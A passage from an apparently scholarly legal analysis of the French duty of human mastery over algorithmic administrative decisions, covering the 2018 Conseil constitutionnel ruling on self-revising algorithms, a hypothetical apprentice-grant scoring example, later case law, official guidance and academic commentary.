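The Conseil constitutionnel set out the duty of mastery after the three conditions, in a separate paragraph. It repeated the statutory sentence, then concluded that an administration may not base an individual decision exclusively on algorithms that can themselves revise the rules they apply, "sans le contrôle et la validation du responsable du traitement" (without the data controller's check and approval).

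The sentence allows two readings. If its last words modify "revising", the court excluded any algorithm able to change its rules without approval, even if it has never done so. If they modify "use", an agency may use a self-revising algorithm if it checks and validates the algorithm, and the dispute is then about how often it must do so. On either reading, a rule that the program changed and nobody approved cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

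The court did not present this limit as a "réserve d'interprétation", a formula that upholds a provision only if the authorities read it in a stated way. Under Article 62 of the Constitution, the court's decisions bind all public authorities, and it has long held that this binding force extends to the reasons that necessarily support the outcome. The limit looks like such a reason, because it is the court's most direct answer to the complaint about self-learning software. An agency's lawyer could still point out that the court used express reservations in other rulings on algorithms.

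The court was stricter about another phrase in the same act. Parliament had allowed the processing of data on criminal convictions "sous le contrôle de l'autorité publique" (under the control of the public authority), words it had copied from the GDPR. The court struck them out because Parliament had not itself decided who could act under that control, or for what purposes. Yet the court rejected in half a sentence the complaint that the provisions on automated decisions were unintelligible. The difference is defensible, since the phrase on convictions granted a permission and the duty of mastery restricts one. But Parliament had defined "maîtrise" only by its purpose, so the courts had to work out what else it required.

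### One grant, three programs

A hypothetical grant can illustrate the limits. A regional council pays 800 euros to apprentices who need tools or transport, and it wants software to decide the applications. The software uses no sensitive data, every letter includes the notice, and an official handles appeals.

In the simplest case, the region's regulation reserves the grant for apprentices with a household income below 20,000 euros a year, and the program compares each applicant's income with that limit. The program may decide alone because the region fixed the rule in advance and can explain in one sentence why someone with 21,300 euros was refused.

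Suppose there are more eligible apprentices than the budget can cover. The region trains a scoring model on 5,000 applications that its officials decided in earlier years. The model gives up to 40 points for low income, 30 for distance from work and 30 for rent, and the region pays everyone who reaches 60. Each January a committee tests a new version on old applications, checks who would gain or lose, and approves it for the year without further changes. The region refuses an apprentice who scores 58, with 24 points for income, 16 for distance and 18 for rent. Although the weights came from data, the region approved them before the first application arrived and can show her how her score was calculated. This program probably also meets the courts' requirements. She could object that no regulation contains those weights, so the program applied rules other than those of the law in force. The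 region can meet that objection by formally adopting the scale, which then becomes an ordinary points system.

In the last version, the program keeps learning after each file and changes the pass mark without approval from anyone at the region. On Monday, an apprentice with 58 points gets nothing because the pass mark is 60. By Thursday, the program has processed 300 more files and lowered the mark to 57, so an apprentice with an identical file gets 800 euros. Under the court's limit, this program may not decide alone.

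If the region keeps a log, it can tell both apprentices exactly which pass mark applied on which day, but not who decided on 57 or why. The unequal outcome is not a defect in itself. If the council voted to raise the income ceiling on 1 January, identical files from December and January would also get different results, but an elected body would have made and published that change.

The Sénat's preferred restriction would have produced a different result. Its text contained the same bans on sensitive data and on fully automated appeals, so the two houses disagreed mainly about which tasks an administration could automate. The Sénat would have limited programs to strictly applying legal rules to established facts, which would have ruled out trained scores. The court's limit depends on the controller's mastery of the program, so it allows the frozen points scale.

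### What validation requires

Approval of each new version distinguishes the frozen score from the moving one. It is enough to answer the senators' complaint about regulatory power, because each version becomes a rule that a public authority has adopted, and to let the region state which rule applied on any date.

Approving each new version of a program does not by itself satisfy the duty of mastery. A committee might approve a version because its results match past officials' decisions on 94 per cent of the test files, without learning why it refuses anyone, and the region would still be unable to explain a refusal. The court also required both "contrôle" and "validation", so officials must check a version as well as sign it off, though the court did not specify how thorough the check must be. If the program sent an official a new version to approve every night, approval would soon become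 the kind of formality that the Conseil d'État later criticised in individual decisions.

The Conseil d'État's opinion on the draft had referred to *prior* human validation. The constitutional court left out "prior", but later validation would not help an apprentice who had already been refused on the basis of a mark that nobody had validated.

It is harder to say what counts as a revision. A benefit ceiling that follows the price index changes every year without a vote, yet it would be odd to call it a self-revising algorithm. But every learning program follows a fixed procedure for updating itself, so a supplier could claim that its real rules never change. If courts accepted that claim, the limit would exclude nothing. The more sensible test is whether the controller has settled the criteria that decide a file, or at least a formula from which anyone can calculate them. A pass mark that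 falls by one point for each week of underspending, under a formula in the region's regulation, would meet this test, but one that depends on patterns the program finds in other people's files would not.

The limit also covers only algorithms that revise the rules "eux-mêmes" (themselves). If the supplier's engineers alter the region's model overnight, the model has not revised itself. The statute still applies, because it requires the controller to ensure mastery of changes to the processing, whoever makes them. The supplier's own tests would not satisfy the controller's duty.

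### A frozen model that nobody can explain

Suppose the region replaces its points scale with a deep neural network, trains it once and freezes it. It scores each file from 200 items, and one file gets 58. The committee has tested the network, can switch it off and can go back to the old scale. A lawyer for the region could call this mastery in the ordinary sense, since people master many tools whose inner workings they cannot describe. She could add that the court deliberately excluded only self-revising algorithms, although Forteza's explanatory note had named deep learning.

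Her argument fails for decisions that the network takes alone, because the statutory sentence requires the region to be able to explain how it processed this person's file. The apprentice would learn nothing from seeing every weight in the network, and the network's overall accuracy does not concern her file. The region would therefore fail in its duty even though the model never changes.

What counts as an explanation is still open to dispute. Software can estimate how much each item contributed to a network's result, and the region could use it to write a letter in which rent counts for 18 points, but such an estimate only approximates the network's calculation. The statute refers to the way the controller carried out the processing for the person, which suggests the actual calculation, although a tribunal might accept a good approximation if the apprentice could use it to contest her result.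 The court's phrase about rules and criteria defined in advance poses another difficulty for the region. It fixed the network before the first file came in, but if nobody can state which criteria the network applies, it is doubtful that the region defined any.

### Why the limit stops at decisions made by the algorithm alone

One reason is procedural: the senators had challenged the provision that authorised fully automated decisions, so the court was not reviewing any rule on decision aids. Another is a matter of principle. When an official decides, a person appraises the applicant's situation, and the senators feared losing that appraisal.

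That reason is weaker in practice. Suppose a regional official reads each file and then sees the score beside the moving pass mark. If she follows the program in nineteen cases out of twenty, the two identical apprentices will probably still get different answers, and she will not know why the mark moved. The senators' point that the administration could not know its own rules applies to her almost as strongly. French law requires written reasons for many unfavourable decisions, which puts some pressure on her to find reasons of her own, since a score below the mark is a poor reason if she cannot explain the mark.

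The ruling therefore strengthens the incentive that Article 47 already gave an agency with a self-updating tool to put an official at the end of the process. Whether adding an official takes the agency outside the limit depends on how a court determines whether a decision rests exclusively on an algorithm. When the constitutional court considered this question for university admissions in 2020, it relied on the procedure laid down by law.

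### From police files to Olympic cameras

A documentary file that the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) compiled for the Olympic Games case lists four earlier rulings as its case law on algorithms. The oldest, 2003-467 DC, concerned automated police files containing information from criminal investigations, which the authorities could also consult for certain administrative purposes. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the court stated in an express reservation that the 1978 ban on decisions based solely on a profile still applied. An authority would make the decision, subject to court review, and the data in the files would be only one element of it. The commentary concludes that a ban on exclusive reliance on an algorithm can be necessary to make particular kinds of processing constitutional, but it does not present the ban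 as a general requirement. In 2018 the court accepted exclusive reliance for ordinary administrative decisions.

In decision 2019-796 DC of December 2019, the Conseil constitutionnel reviewed the finance act for 2020. Article 154 of the act let the tax and customs administrations collect and analyse what people publish on online platforms, as a three-year experiment. According to the Conseil's *Commentaire Décision n° 2019-796 DC du 27 décembre 2019* (2019), the court struck down the part of the article that allowed these methods to be used against people who had ignored a formal notice to file a tax return, because the administration already knew of the offence and had no need to search the internet for it.

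The court upheld the rest, partly because only specially authorised officials of at least the rank of *contrôleur* could run the tools, and a contractor could design the software but could not collect, process or keep the data. The court also left it to the government, under judicial review, to ensure that the algorithms gathered only strictly necessary data. These safeguards concern mastery of a system more than a person's part in one decision, although the 2023 commentary does not use the word *maîtrise* for them.

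The 2020 ruling on university admissions arose from a dispute over access to documents. The students' union UNEF had asked universities for the algorithms they used to sort applications on Parcoursup, the platform that replaced APB. The administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to hand over its algorithmic procedures and source code. In June 2019 the Conseil d'État disagreed. It held that, under the special rule for Parcoursup, only applicants could obtain such information, and only the criteria and methods used to examine their own applications. UNEF pursued similar claims against the universities of La Réunion and Corsica and raised a QPC (*question prioritaire de constitutionnalité*), which lets a party to a lawsuit challenge a statute already in force.

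The Conseil constitutionnel responded by recognising a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, based on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration, under which society may call public officials to account. It upheld the special rule on condition that each institution publish, after the national procedure, the criteria it had applied and how far it had used algorithms. Among the safeguards, it noted that no decision on an application could rest exclusively on an algorithm, because a committee and then the head of the institution must assess the applicant's merits. For that reason the commentary distinguishes the case from the one decided in 2018, so the limit on self-revising algorithms did not apply.

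The court relied on what the law prescribes, and the commentary also describes what committees did. About half of all courses used a spreadsheet supplied by the ministry in 2019. It applies coefficients to school marks, requires the committee to give a mark after reading the file, and records every manual change with a short comment. The compulsory mark is some evidence of a human decision, although a hurried committee could give nearly everyone the same one. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reported in February 2020 that the committees' work was increasingly automated.

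The commentary's reasoning about the national platform is weaker. It does not treat the procedure that sends out offers as fully automated, notably because the *recteur*, the state's regional head of education, can intervene for some applicants, such as those with a disability or without any offer. This adds no human judgment for other applicants, though the order of offers does start from the committees' rankings.

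The Conseil constitutionnel used the word maîtrise again in its Olympic Games ruling. It held that algorithmic analysis of camera images needs particular safeguards because it greatly increases the amount and precision of the information that can be extracted from the same cameras. It then reviewed the act's safeguards, including the ban on biometric identification and the rule that alerts alone cannot justify a decision about anyone. The prefect could authorise the software for no more than a month at a time, and the court added a reservation that he must end the authorisation immediately once its conditions are no longer met. People had to be able to verify the software's criteria and correct any bias throughout its operation, especially if it relied on machine learning. The court concluded that Parliament had ensured that the development, use and any changes of the software "demeurent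 en permanence sous le contrôle et la maîtrise de personnes humaines" (remain permanently under the control and mastery of human persons).

Parliament had called this permanent supervision "contrôle", and the court added "maîtrise". The resulting wording is very close to maîtrise humaine, and the court applied it to software that only assists officials, which the 2018 limit does not cover. The court also extended the requirement of mastery to the software's development, before its use on the public.

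How far this binds Parliament in future is uncertain. The sentence describes what one act achieved, and the court counted it among several safeguards for the right to privacy. According to the 2023 commentary, when the court struck down rules on police drones in 2021, it objected to a combination of features, none of which was unconstitutional on its own. Using the same method, the court could uphold a law without permanent human mastery if the other safeguards were strong enough.

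The court has also relied on different constitutional grounds: the guarantee of rights and regulatory power in 2018, privacy and freedom of expression in 2019, access to documents in 2020, and privacy again in 2023. *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français* (2023), an article on administrative litigation, argues that constitutional law has not yet really integrated digital technology. The changes in grounds give that view some support. The 2025 ruling against extending the video experiment was based on parliamentary procedure and does not concern mastery.

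### The administrative courts

Judgments that apply the duty of mastery are hard to find. The APB case was about criteria, and the UNEF cases were about access to documents. Other claimants challenge the purchase of a system. The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net asked the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2023) to end a 2018 contract between the city and the company SNEF for "intelligent" video surveillance, and the tribunal ruled on 2 June 2023. Such a claim does not concern a decision about a named person, so Article 47 is of little use. Some of the many thousands of judgments that French tribunals deliver each year may apply the duty of mastery, but none seems to have become a leading case.

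There are several likely reasons. Full automation was still rare in 2022, and the duty applies only to fully automated decisions. A claimant who was not told that an algorithm was involved can have a fully automated decision annulled on that ground alone, and one whose income the agency misread can prove the correct figure. Proving a lack of mastery is harder because the claimant must show what an agency does not know about its own software. The constitutional court's remark that a judge may demand the algorithm's characteristics helps with this. If the region could not tell a tribunal how it arrived at a score of 58, that would be good evidence that it lacked mastery.

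Even then, annulment would not be automatic. Where the law leaves the administration no choice, French courts generally disregard complaints about how it reached its decision, so an apprentice whose income is above the ceiling would gain nothing by proving that nobody at the region understood the program. Since the *Danthony* judgment of 2011, a procedural defect leads to annulment only if it may have influenced the decision or if it deprived the person of a guarantee. If the region argued that mastery was only a matter of procedure, the apprentice could reply that the Conseil constitutionnel counted it among the guarantees that made the exception acceptable.

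The duty is binding, but with no judgments to clarify it, its content depends on a single paragraph from 2018. No well-known case settles what evidence of testing a controller must produce, how detailed an explanation must be, or whether a lack of mastery leads to annulment. An agency's lawyers can plausibly argue that documentation and a yearly sign-off are enough, and claimants can plausibly argue that the duty requires more.

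The 2018 ruling also left claimants free to argue in other courts that French law is incompatible with EU law. The constitutional court explained that, when Parliament adapts French law to an EU regulation, the court can strike out only provisions that are manifestly incompatible with the regulation. The ordinary and administrative courts review compatibility more fully and can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The associations challenging the CNAF's scoring of benefit recipients have relied on EU law. One of their pleadings, published by ANAS, a social workers' association, cites Article 22 of the GDPR and argues that Article 47 of the French act does not apply.

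## What official advisers, regulators and ministries have asked for

Few judgments explain what mastery requires, so agencies that want to comply have mostly had to rely on official advice. This advice shows how the institutions closest to the statute understand it and what they would like agencies to do. Disregarding it is not in itself illegal, but it has some legal weight. Since its *GISTI* judgment of June 2020, the Conseil d'État has let people challenge general guidance that has notable effects on their rights or situation. The CNIL also enforces the data protection act, so its guidance is a fair indication of what its inspectors will look for.

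### The CNIL: from each decision to the whole system, and back

The Digital Republic law of 2016 asked the CNIL to lead a discussion of the ethical questions that digital technology raises. According to the CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018), about 3,000 people took part in 45 debates and events. The resulting December 2017 report, titled *How can humans keep the upper hand?* in English, proposes two founding principles. Fairness (loyauté) means that an algorithm should not work against the interests of the people it is supposed to serve. Vigilance means that everyone involved, from the designer to the front-line official, should keep questioning a system whose behaviour may change or surprise them. Vigilance resembles the statute's requirement that the controller master the "évolutions" of the processing, but it also applies to ordinary users.

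The CNIL was more flexible on human intervention in this report than in its opinion on the data protection bill two weeks earlier. It considered moving human intervention from the individual decision to the system, so that people would periodically debate an algorithm's settings and effects over a series of decisions. The income-ceiling program could then run for months without an official opening a file, before a panel reviewed a few hundred refusals. The panel might well notice the applicant with the one-off reimbursement, but too late to help with that winter's rent.

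By 2024 the CNIL's innovation laboratory, LINC, was studying officials who do review each file. *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (Barot, 2024) calls procedures "hybrid" when the law adds a person to an algorithm, and examines how users' misplaced trust in the system and the opacity of its suggestions hinder them. The English version (CNIL, 2024) states that such procedures can work only if the decision-maker can fully assess the output. An official who sees a score of 58 without the reasons for it cannot fully assess it, however much time she has.

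### The Conseil d'État's seven principles

The Conseil d'État (2022) wanted French administrations to use more AI. In its press release for *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, it called for a resolutely proactive policy and presented its principles as the conditions for public trust. But of the 45 administrations that answered its questionnaire, the great majority saw little or no use in decision systems that run without human supervision.

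The study proposes that Parliament or the government turn the requirements that matter most for rights into binding rules. The others would go into guidelines, which agencies should try to follow in proportion to the risk. The seven principles are:

- Human primacy.
- Performance. The agency chooses how to measure errors and decides which level is acceptable. A false alarm from a smoke detector matters far less than an armed drone's false identification of a target.
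- Equity and non-discrimination. Designers choose between competing ideas of fairness and write their choice down.
- Transparency, which includes access to documentation, outside audit and an explanation in simple language.
- Security against attacks.
- Environmental sustainability.
- Strategic autonomy, so that the State does not depend on outside suppliers for essential tools.

These principles can conflict, and the Conseil d'État expects agencies to weigh them against one another.

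Human primacy first requires an agency to show that its system serves the general interest and that any interference with rights is proportionate to the expected benefit. The Conseil d'État preferred to assess this case by case and was wary of blanket bans, including on real-time biometric recognition in public places, which it wanted strictly regulated. It added that a public service may justify a deeper interference than a commercial system because it pursues the general interest, so the principle also gives the administration an argument for interfering with rights.

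The agency must also supervise the system. It decides whether to automate the task, and then what part people will play. The Conseil d'État warned that a model trained only on past decisions will perpetuate them, an effect it called the "fossilisation" of administrative practice. It also described two biases that can unintentionally turn a decision aid into an automatic decision. An official may be unable to get past the first impression a system gives (anchoring bias), or may trust the machine more than her own judgment (automation bias). An approval rate close to 100 per cent is a warning sign, but staff will naturally follow a very accurate tool most of the time. The Conseil d'État would therefore examine all the conditions in which officials decide. The regional official who follows the score in nineteen cases out of twenty would not fail on that figure alone if her part in the decision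 was more than formal.

The draft AI Act required suppliers to let users of high-risk systems disregard a result. The Conseil d'État read this as a guarantee for the administration that uses the system. In its view, the administration can therefore decide how far each official may depart from the system's recommendations, as a matter of internal organisation, depending on how much flexibility it wants.

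Human primacy also requires agencies to limit their dependence on AI systems. An agency needs a plan for continuing the service when the system fails, and a way to reverse the automation if the project turns out badly. Members of the public must always be able to reach a person who can solve their particular problem. The law already entitles people to know the name of the official handling their case, but the Conseil d'État doubted that this right applies when a system handles the case entirely. It suggested a right to human assistance wherever an agency makes electronic procedures compulsory. This right would cover only people with an objective need and would not guarantee access to a physical counter.

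The Conseil d'État asks administrations to treat a machine's error as an indirect human error. It also concludes that nobody should demand more reliability from a machine than from a person doing the same task.

Human primacy covers far more systems than the duty of mastery, since it also applies to decision aids and to processing without personal data. But much of what the statute requires falls outside human primacy. The study treats the ability to explain a result to the person concerned as part of transparency, and independence from suppliers mostly as a matter of strategic autonomy. Human primacy and mastery also differ in legal effect. An agency may give up some human primacy for better performance if it can justify the balance, but it may not let an algorithm decide alone if it lacks mastery of that algorithm.

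In its *Avis relatif à l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022), the national human rights commission (CNCDH) recommends supervision throughout a system's life and a right to human intervention in the decision process for anyone subject to a decision involving an algorithm. Article 47 guarantees a claimant such intervention only on appeal. The CNCDH also proposes a right to a say in how a system's criteria are set, which French law does not give to individual claimants.

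### The Défenseur des droits on partly automated decisions

The Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that defends the rights of people who use public services, had received few complaints about algorithms when it published *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* in November 2024. It explained that people contest the result of a decision and rarely see how the agency reached it. The report lists mastery of the processing among the guarantees that accompany full automation. It uses maîtrise, human intervention and human oversight "de façon substitutive" (interchangeably), while acknowledging that the three terms come from different texts with different obligations. In their place, it distinguishes control of a system, during design, operation and later audits, from control of an individual decision.

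One of its examples shows how much control people can exercise during design. Most universities and schools that rank applicants on Parcoursup rely on the ministry's spreadsheet. Sciences Po Bordeaux wrote its own program, which considers the gap between a pupil's marks and the class average and favours scholarship holders. In 2023, pupils from the "cordées de la réussite", a scheme to widen access to higher education, made up 19 per cent of the candidates that this program counted as admissible. With the ministry's tool they would have made up 3 per cent. The program's designer calls this a sociological choice, and Sciences Po Bordeaux could make it because it had someone who could turn a policy into code. The Défenseur des droits observes that many administrations have neither the technical skills nor the time.

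The Défenseur des droits has stronger doubts about individual decisions. Parcoursup committees have about a month to assess their applications. In 2018 the law degree at Paris I received 14,777 applications, and Paris II received 13,084. A senator reported in 2019 that the first algorithmic ranking at Paris Descartes had eliminated a large share of the candidates. The Défenseur des droits concludes that no human intervened in those cases. It does not blame the committee members, whose task it considers partly impossible.

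Its best evidence comes from Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. An education official makes the assignments with the help of a commission. In 2021 a girl with good marks was refused every school on her list in the first round. Her parents asked for the information behind the decision and found that her sheet showed 0.000 for school results. The education authority replied that a zero could indicate an exemption or an absence. The Défenseur des droits answered that such an unusual figure should have prompted someone to check. The authority had an opportunity to show that the commission had worked on the file, but supplied no trace of it. The Défenseur des droits found that the decision had been fully automated and suspected that many others were. One file is weak evidence of a national practice, but anyone who had read this one would have seen the mistake.

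The Défenseur des droits considers a decision partly automated only if the official takes a positive, concrete and significant step, for instance by doing the same task as the algorithm and choosing between the two results when they differ. Clicking "validate" without checking anything does not count. The Défenseur found examples of real steps in the CNIL's own decisions, such as an individual examination to rule out people who merely share a name. In remote exams, the software may only alert a supervisor to a suspicious situation, and the supervisor must verify it before confirming any suspicion of cheating.

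The official also needs authority, meaning that the organisation recognises her power to act, and competence, meaning the intellectual and practical means to use that power. Citing the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, the Défenseur des droits adds that she must know the algorithm's limits and actually consider whether the case is atypical. Without these conditions, officials risk becoming "amortisseurs moraux" (moral shock absorbers), who take the blame for a system they only partly master. They also have an incentive to follow the system, since an official who overrides it may have to justify herself to her superior, while one who follows it does not.

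In 2014 the Conseil d'État suggested using a non-binding document to set out criteria for real human intervention. Ten years later the Défenseur des droits, noting that this was still slow to happen, recommended compulsory criteria and procedures. Before launching a system, an agency would define what the official does, when, and with what resources, then test whether the human step works.

If such criteria prove impossible to set, it proposes a test devised by the scholar Liane Huttner, based only on the algorithm's result and not on the official's role. A result clear, precise and complete enough to supply the substance of a decision would automatically come under the rules for fully automated decisions. In the regional grant example, a score of 58 against a pass mark of 60 would meet this test even if an official signed every letter, and the region would have the duty of mastery. The test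 would probably not cover a score that only selects people for inspection, as the CNAF's does. For such scores, the Défenseur des droits cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that a credit score can itself be a decision when it plays a determining role in a bank's refusal, and asks whether Article 47 needs clarifying. The CNIL (2026) has since addressed fully automated lending decisions in a recommendation on credit, written for lenders and not for public agencies.

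Many social benefits depend on health or disability data, and Article 47 bans fully automated administrative decisions that use such data. Reclassifying these decisions as fully automated under Huttner's test would immediately make some current practices unlawful. The Défenseur des droits therefore also asked the European Data Protection Board to define sensitive data clearly, and called for a debate on whether the ban is still appropriate.

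Intercommunalités de France (2025), which represents groupings of municipalities, gives local authorities a similar warning in a note on AI. The note lists human control as one of four "myths", along with objectivity, performance and benefits for staff. It discusses maîtrise separately, with transparency and accountability.

### Autonomous weapons

In April 2019 Florence Parly, then minister for the armed forces, said that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. She set three principles for military AI: respect for international law, "contrôle humain suffisant" (sufficient human control), and the permanent responsibility of commanders.

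The ministry's defence ethics committee refined the distinction in an opinion published in April 2021. It rejected lethal weapons that could change their own rules of operation and act without a human commander's assessment of the situation. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set the limits of their use and the weapons could not change those limits by themselves. For example, an air-defence system could intercept a missile faster than an operator could react, within a zone and period that a commander had set.

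This is close to the Conseil constitutionnel's 2018 limit on self-revising algorithms, but the purposes differ. The 2018 limit is meant to ensure that the data controller can explain a result to the person concerned. Nobody owes the target of a strike such an explanation, and here *contrôle* serves to keep the use of force within the law of war and the chain of command. The word "suffisant" leaves open how much control a particular weapon needs.

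### Officials and judges who use generative AI

Any official with a computer can bring generative AI, which produces text or images on request, into an agency's work. In a written reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government described a strategy since 2023 to encourage "un usage maîtrisé et responsable" (a controlled and responsible use) of these tools. The member of Parliament who asked the question wanted officials to be trained so that they "maîtrisent" (master) the tools' opportunities, risks and limits. He was referring to what officials know, while the government meant use within set bounds. Article 47 uses the term in neither sense, and the government's phrase is not specific to AI.

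The administrative courts adopted more specific rules in December 2025. The Conseil d'État's *Charte d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative* sets ethical standards for how judges and staff in these courts use AI. It draws on the seven principles that the Conseil d'État recommended to the rest of the administration in 2022.

The charter also takes inspiration from the 2018 ethical charter of the CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The fifth principle of the CEPEJ charter, "maîtrise par l'utilisateur" in French and "under user control" in English, requires that legal professionals be able at any moment to review the decisions and data used to produce a result, and that they remain free to depart from that result in a particular case.

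Article 47's rule for judges concerns personality evaluations, so it would not cover most of these uses. If a judge has a tool summarise a 300-page file, for example, and the summary leaves out an argument, the judgment may still go wrong. Mastery in this setting means verifying the result. The judge cannot explain how a language model produced the summary, but she can check it against the file and give her own reasons.

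### What the human must know, do and refuse

| Source | What the human must know | What the human must do | What the human can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL, 2017 | The system's settings and effects | Question them regularly | Not settled |
| CNIL, 2024 | Enough to assess the output fully | Judge the individual case | The output, if the assessment is real |
| *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* | The system's limits and the meaning of its results | Supervise, detect anomalies, plan for failure | The agency can stop the system; officials can depart from a result if the agency allows it |
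| Défenseur des droits | How the algorithm works, and when a case is atypical | Take a significant step on the file | The result, with real room for manoeuvre |
| Defence ethics committee, 2021 | The situation and the weapon's limits | Set the limits of use beforehand | Any change to those limits |
| CEPEJ charter, 2018 | The decisions and data behind a result | Review them when needed | The result in a particular case |

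All these bodies expect people to know a system's limits, and none would accept a purely formal approval as human control. But the defence committee has a commander in mind, the CEPEJ a legal professional, and the Conseil d'État mainly an administration acting through its staff. In a resolution on human oversight, the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), which brings together data protection authorities from many countries, recalled an earlier request that organisations identify a person who can hear concerns and start a review. That person need not have made the decision or be able to correct the system.

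These texts often use the same words for different tasks. In the defence texts, *contrôle* means a commander's authority over a weapon, while the Défenseur des droits uses it for anything from a later audit to an official's check of one file. *Maîtrise* means freedom from a tool's suggestion in the CEPEJ charter and moderate use in the government's reply. Of these uses, only the one in the Défenseur des droits's list of guarantees refers directly to the statutory duty, and the Défenseur des droits then treats *maîtrise* as a synonym for the other terms.

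The clearest disagreement is over whether officials must be free to depart from the system's result. The Conseil d'État lets each administration decide. The Défenseur des droits considers significant room for manoeuvre essential to any decision that an agency calls partly automated. The two positions are compatible if the agency accepts the consequences of its choice. It may order its staff to follow the system's score, but it must then treat its decisions as fully automated, stop using sensitive data for them, and be able to explain the score to the person it refuses.

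## How French legal scholars understand the concept

Unlike the advisers, academic lawyers start by asking what administrative law already required before 2018. In 2022 the Conseil d'État noted that there was comparatively little literature on the use of AI in public services. Most French academic writing on the subject deals with algorithms in general, and few authors discuss the mastery sentence in detail, so their views of it must largely be inferred from where they place it in the law and how much they think the older rules already achieve.

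Scholars defend versions of two readings of the duty of human mastery, one that it is old administrative law in new words and the other that it is a phrase that reassures the public and changes little. None of the scholars discussed here presents the duty, as the law now stands, as a right to a human decision.

### The duty to decide for oneself

French law gives each power to a named authority and expects that authority to use it. A decision made by anyone else suffers from *incompétence*, a defect so serious that a court must raise it even when the claimant has not. Courts will also annul a decision that the right authority signed without using its own power, as when a prefect who must consult a committee wrongly believes that he has to follow its opinion. An official who signs whatever a program proposes is in much the same position, so one could argue that the duty of mastery merely repeats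 a rule that French judges have applied for generations.

Gilles Guglielmi, a professor of public law at Paris Panthéon-Assas, comes closest to this view in *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français*. He argues that algorithms raise the same kind of legal problems as before and bring no paradigm shift. He also doubts the value of compliance tools borrowed from the private sector, because the principle of legality already imposes such obligations on public bodies. However, he does not call the 2018 sentence redundant, and describes it as transparency strengthened to the point of intelligibility.

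For Guglielmi, who makes an algorithmic decision depends on what the program produces. If it only selects files or helps to prepare them, its output is a preparatory step and the official remains the author of the decision. If it formulates the whole decision, the process resembles a consultation, but an unusual one, because the authority has put forward no draft of its own. An official who rejects the program's answer must also set her own judgment against its computing power. Guglielmi would then treat the output as a proposal that the authority can only adopt or abandon. Citing the public lawyer Hélène Pauliat, he accepts that calling the authority the author of such an act could be seen as a legal fiction. The fiction is greater because private suppliers usually write the software and may keep the intellectual property.

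He nevertheless thinks the classical theory still holds. An administrative act expresses its author's will, and an authority can express its will in advance by deciding to use an algorithm that it knows will produce complete individual decisions. French law therefore does not need the looser category of "mode opératoire" (way of operating), which Benoît Plessix proposes in his textbook on administrative law.

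This works well for an income ceiling, but Guglielmi himself, drawing on the Norwegian scholar Dag Wiese Schartum, observes that the specialists who turn legal terms into code add many implicit "micro-normes" (micro-rules) that the competent authority may never have wanted. Suppose a region reserves its apprentice grant for people who live alone, and a developer codes this as "no other adult at the same address". The program will refuse an apprentice who rents a room in a shared flat. It is hard to argue that the region chose this rule by choosing the software.

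When an authority expresses its will in advance, that will can only cover rules it knew it was adopting. The duty of mastery requires the authority to have this knowledge, which the old law of competence did not. Under the classical rules, a prefect who consults a committee must make up his own mind but need not know how the committee reached its opinion.

The apprentice might still be able to contest the region's original choice of software by challenging the decision to refuse her. Normally, nobody can rely on the illegality of an individual decision once the time limit for challenging it has passed. The theory of *opérations complexes* makes an exception when earlier decisions exist to make a final one possible, as in an expropriation. Guglielmi suggests that the theory could apply if a program produces such intermediate decisions. The claimant could then contest them when challenging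 the final decision.

### The duty to examine each case

Since the 1920 *Secrettant* ruling, public authorities have had to examine the particular circumstances of each case before making an individual decision. Circulars and guidelines may structure their discretion but must not lead to mechanical or stereotyped decisions. In the 2018 parliamentary debate, opponents of full automation relied on this rule to argue that a machine deprives people of this examination.

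Guglielmi reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the rule is procedural and requires a case-by-case examination, but not necessarily by a human. In his view, an algorithm that uses data specific to each applicant does distinguish between them, and the rule does not require different circumstances to lead to different results. He even suggests that algorithms formally support individual examination, provided that their design and data are free of bias.

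Guglielmi's argument is strong for facts the program receives, but weaker for an applicant whose income exceeded the ceiling because of a one-off reimbursement. The program examined everything in her file, but the file had no field to show that the income was a one-off reimbursement. A human official could miss this too, but could at least read a letter explaining it. Guglielmi's reading limits the applicant to the categories the designers chose, so the legal question becomes whether those categories were adequate. A rule on individual files was not meant to answer that question, because it concerns the design of the system.

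Some scholars turn to the law on guidelines. Guglielmi reports a proposal by A. Boudinar-Zabaleta to treat an algorithm's content, settings and conditions of use as *lignes directrices*, guidelines that claimants can contest and from which officials can depart. Guglielmi accepts this fairly readily for the administration's own staff. He finds it more difficult for members of the public, because the rules protecting their personal data rank higher than guidelines and are more precise.

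### The duty to give reasons

A 1979 act, now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration, requires the administration to give written legal and factual reasons for many unfavourable decisions. "Your income exceeds the ceiling" is a sufficient reason even if the applicant learns nothing about the program that compared the figures.

The case law Guglielmi collects shows that this kind of explanation has to reveal little of a program. In a tax case of May 2018, a few weeks before the data protection act, the Conseil d'État held that the tax administration must specify the files it used, the nature of its processing and how it arrived at the figures behind a reassessment. It did not have to disclose the algorithms, the software or the full results. In 2022, the administrative court of appeal in Paris accepted facts that an algorithm had helped to establish, on the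 grounds that its outputs were coherent and did not contradict one another. In disputes over voting machines, judges refused to appoint experts to examine the software.

Guglielmi argues that lawyers have no interest in examining how the algorithm works internally, because judges treat it as an instrument of the decision and look at its effects. A claimant who alleges discrimination could prove it statistically, without finding the technical bias. This may be adequate where a group of claimants can compare hundreds of results, but a single apprentice with one letter cannot make that comparison. The duty of mastery, unlike the duty to give reasons, helps her by requiring the controller to be able to describe how the program treated her file.

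Testard (2021) argues in *L'administration numérique* that the ordinary liability rules for public bodies can largely accommodate digital tools. In French law, fault usually lies with the service as a whole, whichever official was involved. On this account, replacing an official with a machine does not change which body is responsible, even if that body does not understand the software. Testard admits that the phrase "decision aid" looks like a convenience of language, but he defends the idea behind it on the grounds that programming always reflects human choices and that fully autonomous tools are not a technical reality.

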